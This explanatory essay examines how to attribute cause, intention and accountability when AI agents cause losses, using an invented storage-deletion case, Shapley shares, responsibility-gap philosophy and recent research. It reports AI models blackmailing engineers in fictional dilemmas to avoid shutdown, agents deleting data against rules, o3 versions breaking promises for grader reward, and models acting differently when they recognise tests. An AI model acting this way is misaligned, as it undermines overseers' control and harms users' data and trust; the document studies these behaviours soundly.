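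### Asking for a percentage

Someone who has to split a bill will want percentages that add up to 100. Shapley shares can provide them, but the shares depend on which contributors are listed. If the list for the storage loss contains only the agent's misjudgement and the automatic approval, each gets 50%. Adding the missing copy reduces each share to a third, and adding the user's request reduces it to a quarter, even though nothing about the agent has changed. The degree of responsibility, by contrast, stays at 1 for every necessary factor, however long the list gets.

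A vendor would therefore want to list every precaution the firm neglected, while the firm would want to split the agent's mistake into several smaller ones. An assessor can limit this by treating each party as one contributor. The firm then gets a single share for both the automatic approval and the missing copy, so the firm and the vendor get 50% each, however many of the firm's mistakes are listed. The parties could still argue about whether the engineer and the backup team count as one contributor or two, so it would be best to settle the list of contributors before anyone calculates the shares.

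Omitting a cause is worse than including too many. Sharma compared methods on 545 episodes with known causes, 365 of which were losses due to faulty message delivery. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed all 365 to the agent, assigning it $114,383 in losses that it hadn't caused. This result was inevitable because the method had no variable for lost messages. The experiment therefore measures only how much money is misattributed when that cause is omitted.

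In one episode, a payment confirmation went missing and the bank's messages arrived out of order. The agent never learned that the customer had paid, and the merchant lost $28. Fixing either fault would have prevented the loss, so the Shapley method assigned $14 to each. The agent-only method assigned all $28 to the agent's initial decision not to ship the goods, when it had no evidence of payment.

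Some contributions are negative, so they can't be percentage shares of a whole. One of Sharma's procedures shipped goods at the first sign of payment. Lost messages sometimes stopped it from making a bad shipment, so on balance the faults reduced its losses by 6.8% of the total. Sharma therefore calls the results "signed allocations" rather than "shares".

These tests used fixed procedures, not language models, and Sharma had a complete list of faults and could replay every episode exactly. That makes perfect scores much easier to achieve than after a real loss. Still, the results suggest that a firm that only wants to prevent a repeat can look for the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss, without dividing responsibility. In Sharma's tests, this search took an average of 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280 for the full Shapley calculation, and eliminated all of the losses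 that faults had caused.

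## Judging how far human intentions reach into the outcome

The user's request was necessary for the storage loss, so it has a degree of responsibility of 1 whether or not the user wanted the records destroyed. An assessor needs other evidence to judge how far the loss reflects what people wanted. That evidence must cover both the user, whose intentions reach the agent through an instruction, and the designers, whose intentions reach it through training.

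### From intended to unforeseeable

An outcome can relate to what a person had in mind in four ways:

- Intended: the person acted in order to bring it about, for its own sake or as a step towards something else.
- Foreseen: the person expected it but did not act for its sake.
- Foreseeable: the person did not expect it, but a careful person in the same position would have.
- Unforeseeable: even a careful person would not have expected it.

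*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends the payment but only foresees the damage to the car. Lawyers sometimes use the term "indirect intent" for nearly certain side effects like this, so anyone who reports that an outcome was intended should say which sense they mean.

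Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warning about patients with heart conditions. One of those patients takes it and dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warning, so the death counts as foreseeable even though he didn't foresee it.

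How foreseeable an outcome is depends on how specifically one describes it. After the incidents at Replit and PocketOS, a firm could foresee that an agent might delete something valuable, but it could hardly foresee that the agent would delete this archive at this step. The firm's critics will use the broad description, and its defenders will use the narrow one. A sensible compromise is to describe the outcome only as specifically as the precaution requires. A rule against deleting files that have no copy would have prevented the loss, and the firm could have adopted it without knowing which file was at risk.

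### A counterfactual test of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention asks whether someone would still have acted if the action made no difference to the outcome. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Choose the alternatives to compare with the action. Often the only one is doing nothing.
2. Fix the outcome at whatever value the action would have given it, so that it no longer depends on what the person does.
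3. Compare expected utilities, using the person's own beliefs and preferences. If an alternative is now at least as good as the action, the person was acting to affect that outcome.
4. If it takes several outcomes together to pass, check that no smaller set passes. This keeps out side effects.

Suppose the storage user values the lower bill at 10 units, spends 1 unit of effort on the request, and would lose 1,000 units if the records disappeared. He puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, so the expected loss is 1 unit. The request is worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0.

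If the bill were going to fall anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he wouldn't ask. He therefore intended the saving. If the records faced the same one-in-a-thousand risk whatever he did, doing nothing would be worth −1 and he would still prefer to ask, so the loss was not part of his reason for asking.

He was badly wrong about the risk, since the agent lost the records in 35% of re-runs. At that rate the request was worth 10 − 1 − 350 = −341. His error bears on whether the loss was foreseeable, and it would raise a blameworthiness score based on what he should have known, but it doesn't mean he intended the loss.

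The test can consider several outcomes together because a person may have more than one sufficient reason to act. For example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would therefore suggest that he intended neither. The full test gives the correct result, that he intended both, because he would not plant the bomb only if both deaths were already certain.

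The test identifies which variable a person wanted to affect, but the person may not have wanted the result. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended value is the best of those the person considers possible.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on how the causal model divides events into variables. In a version of the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it before it kills five others. Whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends both if a single variable covers them. Similarly, if "archive deleted" and "records lost" are modeled as one event, the storage agent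 will appear to have intended to destroy the records. Two variables are more accurate, because the agent had judged the archive to be unused.

### Testing an AI agent's intentions

Ward and colleagues adapt this test for AI agents. By their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive anyway. By the same reasoning, the storage agent intended to delete the archive.

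Ward and colleagues also correct a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which can attribute intentions about things an agent can't influence. Suppose a recommendation system earns a reward whenever its user watches something, and earns the most if he falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only in the case where he falls asleep, even though it can't make him fall asleep. Ward and colleagues tie intention to the circumstances in which the system's choice makes a difference.

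Nobody can directly inspect a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a test that needs only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply the test to an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to run to the right because the coin was always on that side. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

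Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

One weakness is that a prompt that guarantees an outcome can easily change something else too. In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It may well have refused because the extra sentence revealed what the text was about. The naive and less likely reading is that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives.

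For the storage agent, a tester could report that the bill has already fallen by 20%, which would serve the same purpose as switching the firm to a flat fee for storage. Testing whether the agent wanted to lose the records is harder. If the tester tells the agent that the archive is already corrupted beyond repair, the records are certain to be lost, but the agent also has a new reason to delete the archive, because the file is useless.

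Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure the evidence for intention with two numbers. The "scope of agency" is the highest probability of the outcome that any way of acting could produce, minus the lowest. The "intention-quotient" shows where the agent's own behaviour falls in that range:

intention-quotient = (agent's probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

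Leaving disk failures aside, the storage agent could have made the loss certain or impossible at any of its first three steps, so its scope at each of them is 1. The chance of a loss, estimated from the re-runs, was 0.35 before step 1, 0.30 before step 2 and about 1 before step 3. Step 4 has no weight because the records were already gone. The average quotient is (0.35 + 0.30 + 1) / 3, or 0.55. If the assessor had set thresholds of 0.25 for unintentional behaviour and 0.75 for intentional behaviour, there would be too little evidence to call the agent's behaviour either one.

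In such cases, Cano Córdoba and colleagues examine similar scenarios. After a car hits a pedestrian, for example, they would check what the car would have done if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. Similarly, an assessor could make it obvious to the storage agent that no other copy of the archive exists. If the agent then kept the archive, the quotient would fall and the loss would look like an accident.

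A high quotient can't distinguish an intended outcome from a foreseen one, though. Bob's fire was certain to destroy Alice's car, so his quotient for destroying it would be 1, even though that wasn't his aim. For an AI agent, the quotient is more useful for identifying accidents than for identifying a purpose.

### The right result by the wrong route

A person's desire for an outcome can cause it without the person bringing it about intentionally. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and knows that he could save himself by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's desire caused the result he had contemplated, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

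Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that once the climber was so upset, he had no alternative to letting go, and that nobody intends an action that is the only one available. This explanation gives the right answer, but it depends on the modeller deciding that he had no choice at that moment.

They also discuss a different occasion, when Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. Similarly, the storage agent deleted the archive deliberately but didn't know that it was the customer records.

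Delegating to an agent creates new opportunities for deviance. Suppose an employee wants the customer records destroyed and tells the agent to delete them. The agent refuses, but while tidying up its temporary files, it wipes the wrong storage volume and the records are lost. The employee passes the counterfactual test because he gave the instruction in order to destroy the records and it led to their destruction, but this happened through a mistake he had not planned.

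A wrong route is harder to define when the user never specified a route. The climber would have had to open his hand on purpose, but someone who tells an agent to get a job done "however you like" has a plan that covers almost any method. An assessor could ask whether the user, on seeing the trace, would recognise it as a way of carrying out the request. The employee presumably wouldn't recognise the accidental wipe that way, because the trace would show a failed instruction followed by an accident, though he would still be answerable for the attempt.

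### Does an agent's choice break the chain?

In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the causal chain from an earlier act to the harm. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are dying down, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns. The forest would not have burned without the cigarette, but Hart and Honoré regard the stranger's act as the cause. If the stranger had thought the petrol was water, his act would not have been fully voluntary and would not have broken the chain.

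An agent's choice of means can reasonably be treated the same way. The storage user never mentioned the archive, and the agent kept it in 65 of 100 re-runs, so the request left much of the outcome open. The argument is stronger when an agent breaks an explicit rule, as the one at PocketOS did, because it seems odd to say that someone who forbade a deletion caused it by assigning the task.

On the other hand, the stranger with the petrol was pursuing his own ends, while an agent is working on the task it was given. The user delegated the task so that the agent would choose the means. Hart and Honoré themselves distinguish between getting someone to act and merely giving them an opportunity. Variation between runs doesn't establish that the agent is free, because rolls of a die vary too. If an agent's choices always broke the causal chain, people could reduce their causal role by giving vaguer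 instructions.

The storage case is easier than this dispute makes it seem. The agent acted on a mistaken belief, and a human employee who made the same mistake wouldn't have broken the causal chain either. The case would be harder if the agent knew the archive was the only copy and deleted it anyway to reach its target. Even then, it seems better to ask how foreseeable that choice was than whether it broke the chain. Foreseeability comes in degrees, so we can judge a user who ignored repeated warnings differently from one whose harmless request led to something bizarre.

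### Varying the instruction

An assessor can measure how much an outcome depended on the user's instruction by changing the instruction and re-running the whole task. The method is the same as for redrawing a step, but each new version of the instruction should differ from the original in only one respect. One version should reword the original without changing its meaning. If rewording alone has a large effect on the outcome, the effects of the other changes are harder to interpret.

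Suppose the assessor does this for the invented storage case, with approval still automatic:

| Instruction | Losses in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the bill by 20% (as the user asked) | 35 | 26% to 45% |
| The same, but delete nothing without a copy | 2 | 1% to 7% |
| No request to cut costs, only to report what is stored | 0 | 0% to 4% |

The loss depends on the request, since it never happened without one. It also depends on what the user left out. Adding one clause to the request prevented about 94% of the losses, more than the 80% that the engineer would have caught by reviewing deletions.

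None of this shows that the user intended the loss. Comparing how much the agent saved in each version would help. If it still cut the bill by 20% when it had to keep uncopied files, losing the records was not necessary to achieve what the user asked for. If the saving dropped to 12%, the assessor would need to find out whether he would have accepted that. A message in which he told a colleague that he didn't care what was deleted would be better evidence of his attitude than re-running the agent.

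The two losses in the second version belong in a separate category because the user had stated what he wanted and the agent did the opposite. More instructions might not help with such failures, but a technical block on deleting uncopied files would.

The test shows which words would have prevented the loss, but not who was responsible for including them. The user had never seen the 35% figure and may have assumed that any competent product would check for copies, so it's unclear whether he should have known to add the clause. The deployer could have put the same clause in the agent's standing instructions, and an assessor can test whether that would have prevented the loss by varying those instructions instead of the user's.

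Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) use this kind of variation on a larger scale in *Propensity Inference*, measuring how 12 features of an environment affect unsanctioned behaviour across 23 models and 11 environments. Half of the features are strategic, meaning they would matter to a system pursuing a goal, and half are not. The researchers also guard against circular analysis, which is using the same data to find an effect and to confirm it. An assessor who tries 20 wordings and reports the safest should test that wording again on fresh runs, because its result may have been luck.

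Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is one reason to be cautious about rates measured in constructed scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem. A reconstructed archive with an unusually explicit warning about copies might look like a test and make the agent more careful than it would be at work. Using the firm's real instructions and files in a sealed copy of its systems would reduce this risk.

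### What designers pass on through training

Designers choose examples and rewards for an agent and hope that the resulting behaviour extends to situations they never considered, because they can't be there to explain what they meant. Two studies from 2026 tested how well this works.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a failure in some of Anthropic's Claude models, which had blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The models had behaved as their designers intended in new conversations, but less reliably when working as agents.

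The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three sorts of dilemma, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 3% |
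| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The advice examples were as effective as the larger set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though a person faced the dilemma in them and the AI only advised. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial, because misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

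Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A good result on a known test is therefore weak evidence that designers' intentions will carry over to a task like tidying a firm's storage.

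In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader scores its answers, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

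Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined what happens when the grader and the designers want different things. An agent that wants to satisfy its grader looks exactly like one that shares its designers' aims for as long as the two agree. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them as follows:

1. They made two copies of a model.
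2. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards some behaviour and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, calls the difference the grader gap:

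grader gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the other authority favours it

They changed the model's beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in a prompt, or recognise it as a test. This avoids much of the ambiguity in the French instructions example.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capability, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish without the tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference between the two conditions therefore grew from 16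 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one.

The gap also tended to grow on coding tasks where the choice was only stylistic, though how strongly varied by task. A version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

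These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that people use. But they show that designers can want honesty and still train a model whose honesty depends on what it predicts will earn a reward. If the storage agent's training tasks had rewarded savings without checking what was deleted, the agent might have learned to neglect backups even though every designer wanted it to be careful.

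An outside assessor usually can't retrain a vendor's model to test how far the designers' intentions shaped the outcome. A more practical option is to ask the developer what its graders checked and how the agent performed on tasks that differed from its training. If no grader penalised the loss of uncopied data, the designers' good intentions were unlikely to affect how the agent treated the archive.

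### How people assign cause and blame

Most people who hear about an incident judge it without any such tests. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied these judgements in five experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. British and American participants read about an AI system that had stolen money by hacking bank accounts. They rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. They also rated how far each party could have foreseen the outcome and how likely the theft would have been without that party.

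In the basic story, a user asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants in the first experiment gave the AI a causal rating of 80 and the user 42. For blame, the ratings were 78 and 45. The other experiments varied who chose the goal and the means, and who else was involved:

| Version of the story | Causal rating | Blame |
|---|---|---|
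| User chooses goal and means | User 82, AI 62 | User 87, AI 47 |
| User chooses goal, AI chooses means | User 51, AI 80 | User 50, AI 74 |
| AI chooses goal and means | User 48, AI 78 | User 49, AI 73 |
| Roles swapped: AI chooses both, person does the hacking | Person 84, AI 56 | Person 87, AI 57 |
| Roles swapped: AI chooses goal, person chooses means | Person 93, AI 27 | Person 94, AI 26 |
| Developer added, user chooses both | User 86, AI 54, developer 78 | User 88, AI 49, developer 78 |
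| Developer added, AI chooses means | User 38, AI 73, developer 82 | User 36, AI 68, developer 82 |
| AI split in two, user chooses both | User 89, language model 52, agentic tool 57 | User 93, language model 48, agentic tool 50 |
| AI split in two, AI chooses means | User 25, language model 69, agentic tool 78 | User 28, language model 70, agentic tool 79 |

Whether the AI chose the means made a large difference. When it chose to hack the bank, participants rated it higher than the user on both measures. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants gave most weight to whoever deliberately chose the harmful act, which resembles Hart and Honoré's view.

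Participants didn't apply that standard equally to people and machines. They gave a causal rating of 93 to a person who decided to hack the bank and 80 to an AI that made the same decision. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they rated the human higher in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

The ratings also reflect more than counterfactual dependence. When the user chose both the goal and the means, participants thought the theft was about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Their written explanations in the first experiment mentioned intention or foresight (26%), autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

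Participants gave the developer high ratings for causation and blame, even though it was far from the theft. In one version, it discovered the danger in security tests and released the system anyway, and in the other it failed to test properly. These ratings hardly differed between the two versions, although knowingly releasing a dangerous system is arguably worse. Participants did rate the developer as better able to foresee the harm when it had seen the test results (81 compared with 62).

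Adding the careless developer reduced the user's causal rating from 51 to 38 but didn't significantly change the AI's. That version also said the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which one would expect to raise his rating. Participants seem to have moved responsibility from the user to the developer.

All five experiments involved the same kind of crime and told participants exactly what each party had done. The storage agent made a mistake and broke no law, so people might judge it differently. The ratings also come from short written stories, whereas a jury would hear days of evidence.

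Even if the results generalised perfectly, they would only show how people judge, not how they should. Describing the AI as a language model plus an agentic tool cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25 and his blame rating from 50 to 28, although he had typed the same request. It's hard to think of a principle that would justify this. His degree of responsibility would be 1 in both stories, because the theft would not have happened without his request. Someone who presents an incident to a board or a court can at least avoid creating the same effect by accident if they describe the user, the developer and the software in equal detail.

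## Deciding whether anyone can be held accountable

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. A causal analysis can identify everyone who contributed to the storage loss, but some may have been unable to prevent or foresee it, and holding them accountable would be unfair. Several philosophers argue that AI systems will cause harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

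### The argument for a gap

The best-known version of the argument comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). In outline:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the instructions give the operator that control. If a candle burns normally and sets a house on fire, the person using it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
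3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour as it works, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it could not have predicted this delay. Matthias thinks that society can't do without such machines, so it will have to address the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

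The third step isn't literally true of most of today's agents, because the underlying model usually stays the same while the agent works. Their behaviour can still be hard to predict. The storage agent, for instance, destroyed the archive in some re-runs and kept it in others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that gaps can arise without learning, for example when a system is opaque or many people contribute to it.

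*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Its programmers designed it to decide for itself, the officer who sent it did not pick the target, and punishing a machine seems pointless. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes it is unethical to use these weapons.

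Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that these arguments cover only one of four gaps:

- A culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame because the system's unpredictability gives everyone a legitimate excuse.
- A moral accountability gap, where people can't explain their decisions to each other. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient why an AI system arrived at a diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap, where citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software behind its decision.
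- An active responsibility gap, where people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. An example is a manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern.

These can occur separately. At the storage firm, the engineer might deserve some blame for switching off approval, even if nobody can explain to customers why the agent classified their records as unused.

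### Control over the decision to deploy

People decide whether to use an agent, what access to give it and which actions need approval, even if nobody controls each step it takes. Matthias accepts part of this. He says in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator if its manual doesn't mention the dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the delay. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

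When a risk is unreasonable and the harm is the one that made it unreasonable, we normally hold the person who took the risk responsible for the harm too, though they may not be responsible for everything that follows. If someone leaves a candle burning next to a curtain and a draught blows the curtain into the flame, their lack of control over the draught is no excuse. The storage firm also had a safer alternative, since the engineer could have left deletions on manual approval.

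The person who works with the agent is often not the one who controls its deployment. If the firm had ordered the engineer to switch on automatic approval, her manager would have made the decision that mattered. The argument from deployment therefore shows only that someone higher up usually had a choice, not that the person closest to the agent is responsible.

### Foreseeing a type of harm

Matthias argues that even if a manufacturer can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, this doesn't help to decide who is responsible, because the prediction is no guarantee against errors. He gives the example of knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance.

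This standard is far too high, because people are almost never certain what their actions will cause. A driver who speeds past a school can't know that a child will step out, but she is responsible if one does. Likewise, if tests had shown the storage engineer that the agent often destroyed uncopied files, she would have had the foresight that responsibility requires.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. In their view, the real problem is that developers may build machines with unacceptable risks.

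A similar argument compares AI systems to bridges, which can collapse without anyone being to blame if everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while lawyers are still debating what they are for AI. Their objection seems right, but it describes a missing standard of care, which regulators and courts can supply. Until they do, careless people may escape blame because nobody can show what a careful person would have done.

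### Whether a gap would matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that such gaps are worth worrying about, though he doesn't rule them out. He describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is responsible because she was negligent. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known of a high risk or had wanted to hurt someone.

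A gap could therefore open only when everybody took due care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe careful behaviour that is blameless when it leads an AI system to do damage, but would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to do the same damage.

Königs also responds to the fear that people who can't fairly be blamed will stop trying to prevent harm. He argues that people can still fairly be blamed for carelessness, made to pay for it and punished. On weapons, he thinks saving a single life matters more than showing the enemy respect by making sure someone is responsible, as Sparrow wants. He says there are other ways to show respect, such as putting up monuments.

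Königs is persuasive about blame, though he explicitly means the penalties people could justly face, not the ones they do face. A negligent firm might still escape penalty if its agent kept no usable trace and nobody could prove what went wrong. He also leaves aside the duty to explain. Customers whose records have disappeared may want to know why, even if the firm took every reasonable precaution.

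Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody can accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them, because a "gap" is by definition something missing that ought to be there. This dispute is mostly about the word, since Königs had already said that if gaps are problems by definition, he is claiming that there are none.

### Duties taken on in advance

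Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates the opposite of a responsibility gap, a situation in which a great many people are responsible. He understands responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can reasonably ask someone to explain and justify her conduct. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

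Neither condition requires fault. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Everyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents, so the driver owes the child's parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best. It would be callous to drive away as if the death had nothing to do with him.

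In one case involving AI, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car accelerates in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener considers both Carol and Dan answerable, along with testers, regulators and anyone else who contributed and had a relevant duty.

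At the storage firm, the engineer, the person in charge of backups and the agent's developer would probably all be answerable. Matthias's argument doesn't apply to answerability, which doesn't depend on having been able to predict or control the agent. But answerability is only half of accountability. Someone can owe an explanation without owing compensation, and explaining the loss to customers would not replace their records.

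Kiener also recognises that when so many people are answerable, it isn't practical to call on all of them, and picking a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone could volunteer. In an earlier article, *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, he asked whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring it. His newer account makes this easier to accept, since the volunteer was already answerable and only gives others permission to turn to her first. A firm could arrange this before it switches an agent on, but it might put forward a junior employee who felt unable to refuse.

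### Blame that lands on the nearest worker

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that blame will fall on the wrong person than that it will disappear. The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and the company behind it. The operator is usually the person closest to the accident, and may have had very little control over it.

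One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. But federal investigators also criticised the company's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers, and Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

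A responsibility gap can make this kind of scapegoating more likely. Following the philosopher John Danaher, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who cannot find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to an engineer using a role with overly broad permissions. That explanation fits the crumple-zone pattern, but it may also be true. To tell whether the engineer was a crumple zone, we would need to know who set up the role and whether the engineer could have noticed the problem. Supervisors can also end up with control in name only when agents do more work than people can watch, as they do at OpenAI.

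In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, by contrast, participants blamed a careless developer far more than the user when the AI had chosen to hack the bank, which suggests that people don't automatically blame the nearest human. However, the participants knew exactly what each party had done, whereas after a real accident the company usually controls the records. The user in the story was also not an employee whose job was to supervise the AI.

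An assessor can check for a crumple zone by comparing a worker's duties with her means of carrying them out. Suppose the storage firm went back to manual approval and the agent sent the engineer 600 requests in an eight-hour day. Even if she took no breaks and did no other work, she would have only 48 seconds for each. If opening a file and looking for a copy took five minutes, she could check at most 96 requests. Blaming her for a bad approval would be unfair, even though she formally had the power to refuse. In the original case she had much more control, because she chose the automatic setting herself.

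### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga claimed in April 2026 to have proved mathematically that accountability can become impossible. They represent people and AI agents as a network in which an arrow from one member to another means the first influences the second. Their theorem concerns loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. For example, the storage agent might send reports to the engineer, who adjusts its instructions in response.

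They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and propose four axioms that a legitimate division must satisfy:

- Attributability: a member can have a share only if it had a causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share can't be larger than the probability it would give the outcome, based on its action and what it knows.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member has a share above some fixed minimum.
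- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem also uses an agent's compound autonomy, which is the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's and one for how often it acts outside her approval. If a loop contains several AI agents, the lowest product counts. Writing *a* for this number and *n* for the number of members in the smallest loop, the proof runs as follows:

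1. Consider an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect. By attributability, everyone else has a share of 0.
2. No member of the loop can give this outcome a probability above 1 − *a*.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no member can have a share above 1 − *a*, so together they can have at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1. This happens whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

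The part of the responsibility that nobody can bear is 1 − *n*(1 − *a*). The invented storage agent had a compound autonomy of 0.72, so each member of its loop could bear at most 0.28:

| Members of the loop | Threshold, 1 − 1/*n* | Most they can bear | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0 |

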